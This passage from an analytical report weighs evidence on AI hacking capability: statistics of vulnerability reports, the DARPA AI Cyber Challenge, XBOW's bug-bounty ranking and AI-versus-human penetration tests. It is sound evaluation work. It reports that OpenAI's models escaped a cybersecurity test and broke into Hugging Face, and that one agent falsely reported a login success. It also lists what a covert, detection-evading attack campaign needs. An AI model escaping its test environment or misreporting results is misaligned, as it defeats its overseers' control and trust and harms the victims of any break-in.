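The true-positive rate is the share of checked reports that prove to be real vulnerabilities. In an invented example, an AI system produces 5,000 reports, experts check 40 chosen at random, and 32 are real. The true-positive rate is 80 per cent, but because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from 65 to 90 per cent. The 5,000 reports could contain about 3,300 to 4,500 real vulnerabilities. If the experts had checked 400 and confirmed 320, the interval would run only from 76 to 84 per cent.

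The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If the company sent the experts its 40 most convincing reports, the rate for the rest could be far lower, and it can't be calculated from those 40.

Unanswered reports cause a similar problem. The true-positive rate for the fuzzing CVEs is 80 per cent if one counts only the 182 that were acknowledged or invalid. Out of all 339, the rate is 43 per cent if only the acknowledged CVEs are real, and 89 per cent if every ignored or reserved one is real too. A published rate means little unless the publisher explains what happened to the reports that nobody ruled on.

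There also needs to be a rule for counting duplicates. In the Windows experiment, the two most productive models submitted 203 reports. Of these, 172 described a real flaw that the model had not already reported, 20 repeated a real flaw that it had, and 11 failed validation. So 95 per cent of the reports described real flaws, but only 85 per cent added a flaw to that model's list. The total of 248 unique flaws for all seven models is the sum of their separate lists, so it may count the same flaw more than once.

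The choice of what to count can change a headline figure even more. *MobileCybench* reports 77 test configurations in which an AI agent triggered a flaw, but these involved only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. Separately, the team disclosed 23 previously unreported findings, and maintainers had validated 12 of them. All four counts are correct, but only those 12 findings had been confirmed by anyone outside the team.

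### From one success to a level

One confirmed success proves that a capability exists, if luck and hidden human help can be ruled out. It doesn't prove that the system would succeed again. Simecek and colleagues ran each model four times under identical conditions. In 62 per cent of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed the same flaw in at least one other run. On average, a single run found 68 per cent of the flaws that the same model found across all four.

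That unreliability is a minor problem for a defender who can scan the code every night, but it may be a much bigger one for an attacker with one chance to get in before an alarm sounds. RAND's levels concern the chance that an operation succeeds, so evidence about them has to include failed operations.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system working at the OC3 level finds and exploits a new flaw in 60 per cent of attempts, and a system at OC2 does so in 20 per cent. If one attempt succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. An observer who had given OC3 a 20 per cent chance and OC2 an 80 per cent chance started with odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three makes the odds 3 to 4, which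 raises the probability of OC3 to about 43 per cent.

Now suppose the developer made 20 independent attempts and announced only that at least one had worked. A system at OC3 would almost certainly achieve that, and a system at OC2 would do so 98.8 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to 1.01, so the observer learns almost nothing about the level. If the developer instead disclosed that exactly 12 of the 20 attempts had worked, the ratio would be about 2,000.

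The real estimates are vaguer. RAND puts the chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day at 20 to 40 per cent for OC2 and 60 to 80 per cent for OC3, so one success multiplies the odds in favour of OC3 over OC2 by between 1.5 and 4. This evidence is useful but far from decisive, and it concerns only this technique.

A result that a weak attacker could also achieve has a likelihood ratio near one, so it is weak evidence of skill. A hacking quiz is an example, because an amateur with a good memory might pass it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that question-and-answer scores alone may not reflect an attacker's higher skills. It rates capture-the-flag exercises and practical exploitation tests much more highly.

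### Why a lack of attacks proves little

An AI attack appears in the evidence only if someone with access to a capable model wants to attack, defenders notice, and investigators can tell that AI did the hacking. The test scores could therefore be right even though no attacks were seen after GPT-5.5's release, which the sceptics took as a reason to doubt them.

If these steps had probabilities of 50, 40 and 50 per cent in a given year (invented figures), a recognisable AI attack would occur in only 10 per cent of years even if the capability existed. A quiet year, one without such an attack, would have a probability of 90 per cent if the capability existed and 100 per cent if it didn't. For someone who began with a 50 per cent estimate that the capability exists, a quiet year should lower that estimate only to 47 per cent. If each step had a probability of 90 per cent, a quiet year should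 lower it to 21 per cent. A quiet year is therefore good evidence against the capability only where many people have both the means and a reason to attack and where monitoring is excellent.

A rise in attacks is hard to interpret for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that more observed attacks could reflect help from AI or better detection.

Recorded failures are stronger evidence against an estimate. Suppose a system has an estimated success rate of 60 per cent, but it fails in ten independent attempts on targets that a skilled team could break into. If the estimate were right, ten failures in a row would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The result would contradict the estimate, but it would not prove that the system lacks the capability altogether, because a system with a true success rate of 25 per cent would fail ten times in a row about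 6 per cent of the time.

But the attempts have to be a fair test of hacking skill. A system might fail because of an obstacle that has little to do with that skill, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. Kirgis and colleagues note that when every agent fails at the same barrier, researchers can ask how the agents would perform without it. And if a system searches a well-tested program and finds no flaws, nobody knows whether there were any to find.

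### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

There is a way to estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software in which one team reviews the code for flaws, leaves them unfixed, and waits to see how many a second team finds. If the first search finds n1 flaws, the second finds n2, and m flaws are in both lists, the estimated total is

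N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose each search finds 60 flaws and 36 are in both lists (invented numbers again). The second search found 36 of the first search's 60, or 60 per cent. If it was equally good at finding the flaws the first search missed, its own 60 finds are 60 per cent of the total, so N = 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. Together the two searches found 84 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 16 that neither found.

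Epidemiologists use the same formula to count cases that are missing from official registers. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for using it. The sources must be independent, their entries must be matched correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing, and the population must not change during the count.

Two searches with similar AI models violate the first and third conditions. Suppose the program contains 200 flaws, and models of this type have a 60 per cent chance of finding each of 100 flaws but cannot find the other 100. The two searches still produce lists of 60 flaws with 36 in common, so the formula still gives 100. That estimate implies that 16 flaws remain undiscovered, but the true number is 116 because the estimate leaves out the flaws that such models cannot find.

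Real models tend to find and miss the same flaws. In the experiment by Simecek and colleagues, when the models had a generated briefing as well as the code, all ten found the same 21 of the 95 flaws and missed the same 11. If the models' successes had been unrelated, one would expect less than one flaw in each group, given their individual success rates. Nine of the 11 missed flaws were in programs written in C, the language of much basic internet software. Reports to the Linux project suggest a similar overlap. Its lead maintainer, Linus Torvalds, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list*.

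This kind of dependence makes the estimated total too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains the effect for medical registers and recommends using at least three sources to assess the dependence. For software, a third search would help most if it worked differently from the first two, such as by fuzzing or human review.

Some researchers doubt that the method can work for software at all. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, objects that fuzzing runs are not independent and that it is often unclear when two crashes are the same vulnerability. He also argues from the theory of computation that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited. If he is right, a large overlap between two AI searches can show that those tools have little left to find,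 but not that few flaws remain in the software.

### What an operation needs besides flaws

Besides picking victims, as in the Oracle case, an attacker with a working exploit has to get from the first machine to the valuable ones and keep access to them. To sustain a campaign for months, the attacker also needs:

- servers, network connections and software from which to run the attack, and replacements when a provider shuts them down;
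- a covert way to direct tools and compromised machines, and to share what each part of the operation has learned;
- money and, if AI does the work, enough computing power;
- ways to avoid detection and to recover after defenders respond;
- the ability to change methods when the first ones stop working.

A person can supply some of these for an AI system, for example by renting the servers. That makes the operation easier for the system, but it may also leave traces that lead investigators to the person. The division of labour matters a great deal for evidence about levels. If experienced criminals arranged everything except the exploit, the attack supports a claim about AI's skill at exploits but is no evidence that a novice could have run the operation.

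### Why company reports are not ground truth

In testing, ground truth means the known right answers an evaluator uses to score a system. Simecek and colleagues had such answers for their 95 flaws, including the location, cause and impact of each. The real-world results that companies report involve real software and sometimes real victims, but they are not ground truth in this sense, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a browser, and the company usually decides which results to publish.

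Outside confirmation also has limits. A maintainer who fixes a flaw has confirmed that it exists, but normally can't check whether the AI found it alone, how many searches failed first, or whether an engineer chose the file. The company is often the only source for those facts, and it may be selling the system.

Companies can reduce this problem by publishing more. Simecek and colleagues all worked for or with AISLE, which had found the flaws used in their test. They ask readers to treat the test as built by a vendor, and they released their data and raw results so that others can audit them. But an automated judge scored the answers, and no person audited its decisions.

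The victim of an attack may have separate evidence of what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS attributes the description of what the models did to OpenAI's preliminary account, but Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own logs. Such logs can confirm which machines an attacker reached and when. They are much less useful for establishing what instructions or help the models had received, because that evidence is on the attacker's side.

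## What did the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge show?

DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. The organisers planted flaws in copies of open-source programs and had AI systems find and repair the flaws without human help. The contest therefore used real software and, unlike company reports, had a list of known flaws to check results against. The systems also found some flaws that nobody had planted, and only those can count as real-world outcomes.

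Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They used the official database, the code of all seven finalist systems and conversations with every team. Several of them had competed, many of them for the winner, Team Atlanta, and a gift from that team helped fund the work, so they were not neutral observers.

### The rules

Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that reads source code, looks for vulnerabilities and writes patches on its own. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Before the final, though, each finalist received $2 million and had a year to refine its system.

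Experts wrote the planted flaws by hand, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes Team Atlanta's repair component. Most of the flaws imitated past ones without copying them, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. The final had 16 full scans, in which a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and 32 delta scans, in which any planted flaw was in a recent set of changes that the system could see. The programs ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code.

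To prove a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that made the software misbehave, usually by crashing. Such an input is a proof of concept rather than an exploit. It went through a fuzz target, a small program that passes data to one part of the software. The organisers call the fuzz target a harness, but it is unrelated to the harness around a model.

A proof earned between 1 and 2 points and a working patch between 3 and 6, depending on how quickly the system submitted them. Systems could earn up to 1 point for judging whether an automated warning about the code was correct, and up to 7 for linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw. They could lose 7 points for a wrong link. The organisers also reduced a system's points on a challenge if many of its answers were wrong, by 6 per cent if half were wrong and by 13 per cent if 60 per cent were.

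Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its system, dates the scored round to 26 June 2025 and gives time limits of 6 or 12 hours per challenge. Online, the systems could reach only approved language models and the resources they needed to build software, so they couldn't look up published solutions.

The scoring rewarded fixing vulnerabilities far more than finding them. The points and spending in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The share of correct submissions comes from the award slides by DARPA's programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

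| Team (system) | Points for proofs | Total points | Correct submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 79.6 | 392.8 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 52.4 | 219.4 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 54.3 | 210.7 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 52.3 | 153.7 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 47.8 | 135.9 | 95% | $57,800 |
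| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 70.1 | 105.0 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 1.5 | 9.6 | 43% | $7,800 |

The final ranking is a poor guide to skill at finding flaws. BugBuster earned the second-most points for proving flaws but finished sixth, largely because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped scoring partway through, probably after a challenge based on the network analyser Wireshark filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled files. Lacrosse's scheduler ran out of memory, and the system then did little except submit more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to such failures.

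### 54 flaws out of how many?

The August 2024 semifinal tested the competing systems on five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. The systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them, according to DARPA (2024). Carney's slides put the total number of planted flaws at 59, so the systems found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. A message on an Openwall mailing list (2024) noted at the time that the systems did well on the web server Nginx but struggled with the much larger Linux kernel.

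In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. Better AI does not account for all of the gains, because the programs, rules and budgets had also changed.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final results as 86 and 68 per cent of 63 planted flaws, but Carney's slides gave 77 and 61 per cent of 70. An editor's note in the announcement says only that the competition administrator settled on 63 "upon further review".

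The seven missing flaws were probably in five challenges that Zhang and colleagues exclude, which had no fuzz targets and which the organisers did not score. Carney counted 53 challenges from 28 code repositories, while Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges from 24. Excluding the five accounts for both differences, because four of them used projects that appeared nowhere else in the final and the fifth used OpenSSL, which also had a scored challenge. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues confirm that the missing flaws were in those five challenges.

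The systems patched 68 per cent of all 63 vulnerabilities and 80 per cent of the 54 they found. DARPA's announcement also describes the 68 per cent, incorrectly, as a share of the vulnerabilities they found.

These totals also combine the results of seven systems. Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. FuzzingBrain's developers report that it also found 28, including six zero-days. Each therefore found fewer than half of the planted flaws.

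Carney's slides define the published cost of about $152 per task as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a set of links. The figure can't be the cost of finding a flaw, because the teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models, and 72 flaws (54 planted and the 18 real ones in DARPA's count) at $152 each would have cost only about $11,000.

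### How Atlantis worked

Atlantis ran several methods side by side and let each use the others' results. Zhang and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

1. *Collect sample inputs.* Before the contest, Team Atlanta gathered inputs from public databases. Atlantis matched them to the fuzz targets, so its fuzzers could start from data in roughly the right format.

2. *Fuzz in parallel.* Many fuzzers altered these inputs and shared the promising ones. Atlantis steered some of them towards parts of the code that looked dangerous.

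3. *Get past obstacles.* When a fuzzer stopped reaching new code, a language model read the code that blocked it and wrote a short Python script to produce suitable inputs. Atlantis also used concolic execution, a form of program analysis that follows one run of a program, records the conditions it meets and calculates an input that would take a different path.

4. *Search the code directly.* Language models, a code-analysis tool called CodeQL and a list of risky operations pointed to possible flaws. One AI agent then tried to write an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to make that input trigger the flaw. They could read logs and inspect the running program with a debugger.

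5. *Exchange near misses.* Fuzzers received the agents' failed inputs, since a small change might turn one into a crash. Agents received inputs from the fuzzers that had reached suspicious code without triggering anything.

6. *Repair and check.* Eight patching agents with different designs worked on a fix until one produced a valid patch. Atlantis rebuilt the program, ran the proof again and ran the project's own tests. A language model also judged whether the patch dealt with the cause. Before submitting, Atlantis tried the patch against other proofs, because one fix can resolve several crashes.

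Nobody has measured how much each part of the systems contributed, which would require rerunning them with parts removed. But indirect evidence suggests that language models mattered. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain searched mostly with basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone missed.

Automatic checks were much less reliable for patches than for crashes. Zhang and colleagues gave two general-purpose patching agents a proof of each planted flaw and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38 per cent from one agent and 46 per cent from the other. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but made the colours at the edges of pictures wrong. Among the leading finalists, the most accurate systems got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. Diecks reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that researchers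 reviewed 630 AI-written patches after the contest and found 20 to 40 per cent of them wrong, even though they had passed all automatic checks.

### What could fuzzing alone have found?

Fuzzing is decades older than language models, so discovering a flaw that an ordinary fuzzer finds within hours is weak evidence of AI hacking ability. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard parallel fuzzer on the planted flaws to see how many it could find. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours per fuzz target, repeated the experiment three times and counted every flaw it found at least once.

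| | Planted flaws | Fuzzer found | AI systems found, fuzzer missed | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

(The last column follows from the others by subtraction.) More than half of the planted flaws needed no AI. That was partly deliberate, because the organisers made many of the C flaws easy to find so that they could test repair. The fuzzer also had an advantage over the contestants, because it ran only on fuzz targets known to reach a planted flaw. But fuzzing for more than six hours might have found more flaws.

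The 22 flaws that only the AI systems found are better evidence of what language models add. Some were in code that runs only after the program has decompressed the input or decoded its text. Random changes to compressed data usually corrupt it, but a model can write the harmful content first and then compress it. Models also worked out the structure of complicated file formats by reading the source code. They did worse when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption, where small errors added up.

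But 15 of the 22 were in delta scans, which covered code changes of between 163 and 1,407 lines. The organisers had therefore already narrowed the search a great deal, much as the testers in HoF-Bench did by naming the files to read. An attacker can get similar help from a project's public record of changes if the flaw is new, but has to search without it for an old flaw in a large program.

### The real flaws

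In August 2025 DARPA reported that the teams' systems had found 18 real flaws, six in C code and 12 in Java. The maintainers of systemd, a basic component of many Linux systems, had independently found and fixed one of the six. The teams also supplied 11 patches, all for Java, including three without a proof of the flaw.

Later counts are higher than DARPA's. Zhang and colleagues list 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them with patches, and every finalist found at least one. *Hack to the Future*, Woeste's 2026 account of the disclosures, gives 27. None of the three accounts explains why the figures differ, but DARPA published its count while disclosure was still under way.

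These flaws provide evidence that the planted ones can't, because nobody had guaranteed that they existed. Some of the delta scans contained no planted flaw at all. The Open Source Security Foundation also brought in OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews. OSTIF chose an outside security company, Ada Logics, to check the findings before telling maintainers, and Ada Logics reproduced all 27.

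Woeste reports, however, that some findings were not security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect errors of any type when processing a file, so an input that only causes an error doesn't count as a security flaw. In at least one case, Google's free fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz had already found the flaw and the project hadn't fixed it. Projects fixed other flaws before the reports arrived, probably because teams had sent them new fuzz targets and ordinary fuzzing then found the same flaws. Ordinary fuzzing may have missed those flaws earlier because it lacked a good fuzz target.

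Most of the 15 Java flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list made a program run out of memory or exceed its limit on nested calls. An attacker might use such a flaw to stop a service, but it doesn't give him control of the machine. The ten flaws in C included four integer overflows and a memory leak. Two others, a heap buffer overflow in the download tool curl and a stack buffer overflow in Wireshark, may be more serious. In both, a program writes or reads beyond the memory set aside for some data, and attackers can sometimes use that to run their own code. The published accounts do not establish that anyone could have done so here.

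Thirteen of the 25 were in POI and another Java document library, PDFBox. Woeste's list of affected projects omits both, along with Wireshark and systemd. Her list may be incomplete, or the maintainers may not have regarded the findings in those four projects as security flaws. If they didn't, fewer than half of the 25 were vulnerabilities as the CVE Program defines them. The contest is therefore good evidence that AI systems could find unknown faults in widely used software, but weak evidence that they could find serious ones.

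### After the contest

All seven teams had to publish their systems as open-source software. Many of these systems depended on the competition's infrastructure, so outsiders found them hard to reuse. Team Atlanta has since released OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers or in the cloud.

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000. They first had to adapt the systems to find real flaws instead of planted ones and to write readable reports, so the vulnerabilities they found can't be credited to the contest versions alone.

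Some teams have published how many of the vulnerabilities they found were confirmed by maintainers. FuzzingBrain's developers report 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more when Woeste wrote. The confirmed shares are 69 and 68 per cent, but maintainers may not yet have responded to some of the remaining reports. The totals may also overlap with DARPA's 83.

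Adoption outside open-source projects has been slow. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to examine medical devices, because the devices' software often comes without source code.

### Discovery without intrusion

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had autonomous systems find, patch and exploit flaws, but only in simplified programs. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software but dropped exploitation. No system had to gain control of a machine, enter a network or avoid a defender. The contest therefore tested only the first half of "finding and exploiting an individual zero-day", a technique that helps to separate OC3 from OC2 on RAND's scale.

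Even for that half, the results aren't clear evidence of OC3. A single competent professional can run a fuzzer, and a fuzzer alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The 22 flaws found only with AI show that it added real skill, but the organisers didn't measure how many of those a human professional would have found in the same time. The contest also provides no evidence about novices, because specialists spent a year building each finalist's system.

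The results are also old by the standards of late 2026. Atlantis relied mainly on OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, and other teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Team Atlanta spent the most on language models, using $29,400 of its $50,000 credit. The contest therefore shows that autonomous discovery worked on real code by mid-2025, but it does not set an upper limit on what newer models can find.

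## What does a high place on a bug bounty leaderboard prove?

Unlike in the AI Cyber Challenge, an AI system in a bug bounty usually tests a company's live website without seeing the code, and the company decides whether each report describes a real problem. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, ranks the researchers who send in reports. In June 2025 the startup XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place in the US ranking. XBOW had tested its system against human professionals the year before, so readers can compare its test-based claim with the system's later results on real targets.

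### A test against five professionals

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), written by XBOW's founder, describes 104 exercises that XBOW commissioned from penetration testing firms. Each exercise hid a flag behind flaws typical of web applications. The exercises were new, so their solutions could not have been in any model's training data.

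Five testers, ranging from junior to principal, had 40 hours to solve as many challenges as they could. XBOW's system attempted the same challenges without human help and solved 85 per cent. The principal tester, Federico Muttis, who has more than 20 years of experience, also solved 85 per cent. The tester one rank below him solved 59 per cent.

The "top human" in the title was therefore one man. XBOW did better than everyone on the easy and medium exercises but came second to him on the hardest. Its time of 28 minutes works out at 16 seconds per exercise, so it must have attempted many at once, and the total doesn't measure how much work it did. If these exercises are a good guide to real websites, XBOW should find many ordinary flaws there and do less well on difficult ones.

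### What happened to the 1,060 reports

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* counts nearly 1,060 reports and lists how the bounty programmes had dealt with them. The last column below shows how each outcome affects a researcher's reputation, the score used for the ranking, under HackerOne's published rules for paid programmes.

| Status | Meaning | XBOW's reports | Reputation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The owner has fixed the flaw | 130 | +7 |
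| Triaged | The report has passed review, but there is no fix yet | 303 | +7 |
| New | Nobody has assessed it | 33 | None yet |
| Pending | The owner is still reviewing it | 125 | None yet |
| Duplicate | The owner already knew of the issue | 208 | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report |
| Informative | The owner does not intend to act on it | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | There is no valid, reproducible issue | 36 | −5, or 0 if the sender withdrew it |
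| Total | | 1,044 | |

The statuses add up to 1,044, and XBOW doesn't explain the other 16 or so. Most of the triaged reports went to disclosure programmes, which accept reports but generally don't pay for them.

Counting strictly, only the resolved and triaged reports are confirmed, which is 433 of the 1,044 listed reports, or 41 per cent. A more generous count includes duplicates, because someone else had usually reported the same flaw, and leaves out the 158 reports that nobody had ruled on. That gives 641 of 886, or 72 per cent. Intigriti, a rival platform, also counts informative reports as valid when it rates researchers. By that definition XBOW would score 96 per cent, but informative reports are poor evidence of hacking ability because the owners saw nothing in them that needed fixing.

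XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission, but its own list contradicts this. Its severity figures also don't show how many of the 433 accepted reports described serious flaws. For the latest 90 days, it gives 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low ratings. That is 885 in total, about twice the number of accepted reports. Even if every duplicate, every undecided report and all 16 unlisted ones had a rating, at least 70 of the rated reports must have been classed as informative or not applicable.

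### How volume wins a ranking

Researchers also earn a bonus for each bounty. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation* describes the original scheme, in which the bonus depended on how the payment compared with the programme's average. It was 10 points for an unusually small bounty, 15 for one below average, 25 for one above average and 50 for an exceptional one. Including the 7 points for an accepted report, a report with an unusually small bounty earned 17 points and one with an exceptional bounty earned 57, so four reports with unusually small bounties earned more than one with an exceptional bounty.

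HackerOne publishes a second score, Impact, to correct for this. Its *Expanding Reputation* defines Impact as the average number of points per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* puts XBOW's score at about 17. If the original bonuses still applied, a researcher with four bounties somewhat below the programme's average for every one above it would score 17. Other mixtures give the same score, but few include many exceptional finds.

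Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. This is close to what the 2024 exercises suggested, but the match is imperfect because a bounty reflects the harm a flaw could do, and a dangerous flaw can be very easy to find. De Moor disputed the view that XBOW found only simple flaws.

Earnings and working hours don't count towards reputation except through the bonuses. De Moor said that XBOW's bounties had so far brought in less than the system cost to run. The ranking also doesn't account for how many targets a researcher tried. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW's account doesn't include the number it scanned. Finding 433 accepted flaws would be much more impressive on 1,000 websites than on 100,000. Without the number of targets, no one can compare XBOW's results with RAND's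 probabilities for a single target.

The comparison with people was also unequal, since XBOW had venture funding and a staff of security and AI specialists. In August 2025 HackerOne began to list individual researchers separately from what its *Hacking in the Age of AI* calls AI-powered collectives. XBOW stopped trying to climb the leaderboard that month. A ranking of this kind cannot establish XBOW's (2025) claim that its run had proved an AI could perform "at the highest level of security research".

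### The people around the system

People helped prepare XBOW's attacks, although the company describes its system as needing no human input, and that may be true of the attacks themselves. Staff and language models first read the rules of each bounty programme. They made some mistakes, and one programme that banned automatic scanners expelled XBOW. Software then scored possible targets by signs such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages, and grouped near-identical copies of the same site so that the system would not waste time on them. XBOW also concentrated on particular types of flaw.

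After the system reported a flaw, a program called a validator checked it. For example, cross-site scripting lets an attacker use a website to run code in a visitor's browser. To check for this flaw, the validator loaded the page in an automated browser and tested whether the code ran. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, warned against trusting a language model's claim to have found a flaw. Some of the validators did use language models, according to XBOW's own account. XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before sending it, because HackerOne's rules required this for automated tools.

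The confirmed share therefore measures the system, its validators and its human reviewers together. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on the type of flaw. Yet 245 of the 886 reports with a decision, or 28 per cent, were classed as informative or not applicable. Both figures could be right, since a validator can confirm that a website behaves as described and the site's owner may still not care, for instance because the programme excludes flaws in other companies' software.

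Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such tools find are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. Recognising other flaws, such as a refund procedure that lets a shop's customer claim the same refund twice, requires knowing what the shop intended. But XBOW also found something less routine, a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day in RAND's sense) in GlobalProtect, which the security company Palo Alto Networks makes for connecting to office networks from outside. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

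### People and AI on the same live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison. In the study, ten professionals and several AI systems attacked about 8,000 machines on the network of a university computer science department. Each had an ordinary student account. The professionals were paid $2,000 each and were expected to work for at least ten hours.

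The researchers gave each valid finding points for severity and for how hard it was to detect and exploit. They built a harness, ARTEMIS, which hands tasks to sub-agents, keeps notes over many hours and tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The table compares the two versions of ARTEMIS with the best human and three systems that used existing harnesses. Cybench is the collection of capture-the-flag exercises that SaferAI used in its risk models.

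| Entrant | Cybench score | Reports | Valid | Live score | Rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | – | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | – | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | – | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

Three further systems found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck at the start.

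GPT-5 did about equally well on Cybench in both harnesses, and Lin and colleagues attribute the small difference to chance. On the live network, it scored almost three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. Within CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on the exercises but scored lower on the network. The exercise scores predicted the live results poorly, at least in this small sample, probably mainly because the exercises don't require a system to organise ten hours of work across thousands of machines.

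ARTEMIS worked much as the professionals did, but it could investigate several leads at once. One professional noted a promising server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its login page. But it struggled with graphical interfaces, and it missed a way to control Windows machines that eight of the ten professionals found. It sometimes reported that a default password had worked when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

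To find out why the GPT-5 version had missed some flaws, the team gave it hints about four that people had found. It found each one with at least one level of hint, but only one of the four when it was told just which machine to examine. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it, which agrees with the effect of hints in AGENTCYBERRANGE.

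The abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Its second place also calls for caution because each system had only one or two runs. The researchers had revised their harness after studying how one of the professionals worked, which may have helped it on this network. Most importantly, the department's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

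### The flaws that a leaderboard can't count

A bounty record lists the flaws a system found but not those it missed. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, addressed this by testing systems on three deliberately vulnerable applications in which experts had identified 108 flaws. Most of the team worked at Ethiack, a security vendor. They ran each of nine combinations of harness and model three times on each application, giving the systems only the application's address and a general instruction to find everything.

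No combination of model and harness found all the known flaws in a single run. The best overall was Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 81 per cent of its reports were correct. The same model in a harness called Strix raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws. Merging three runs of the Strix combination nearly doubled the share of flaws it found. With a third harness, PentAGI, false alarms accumulated over the three runs, and the share of reports that were correct fell markedly.

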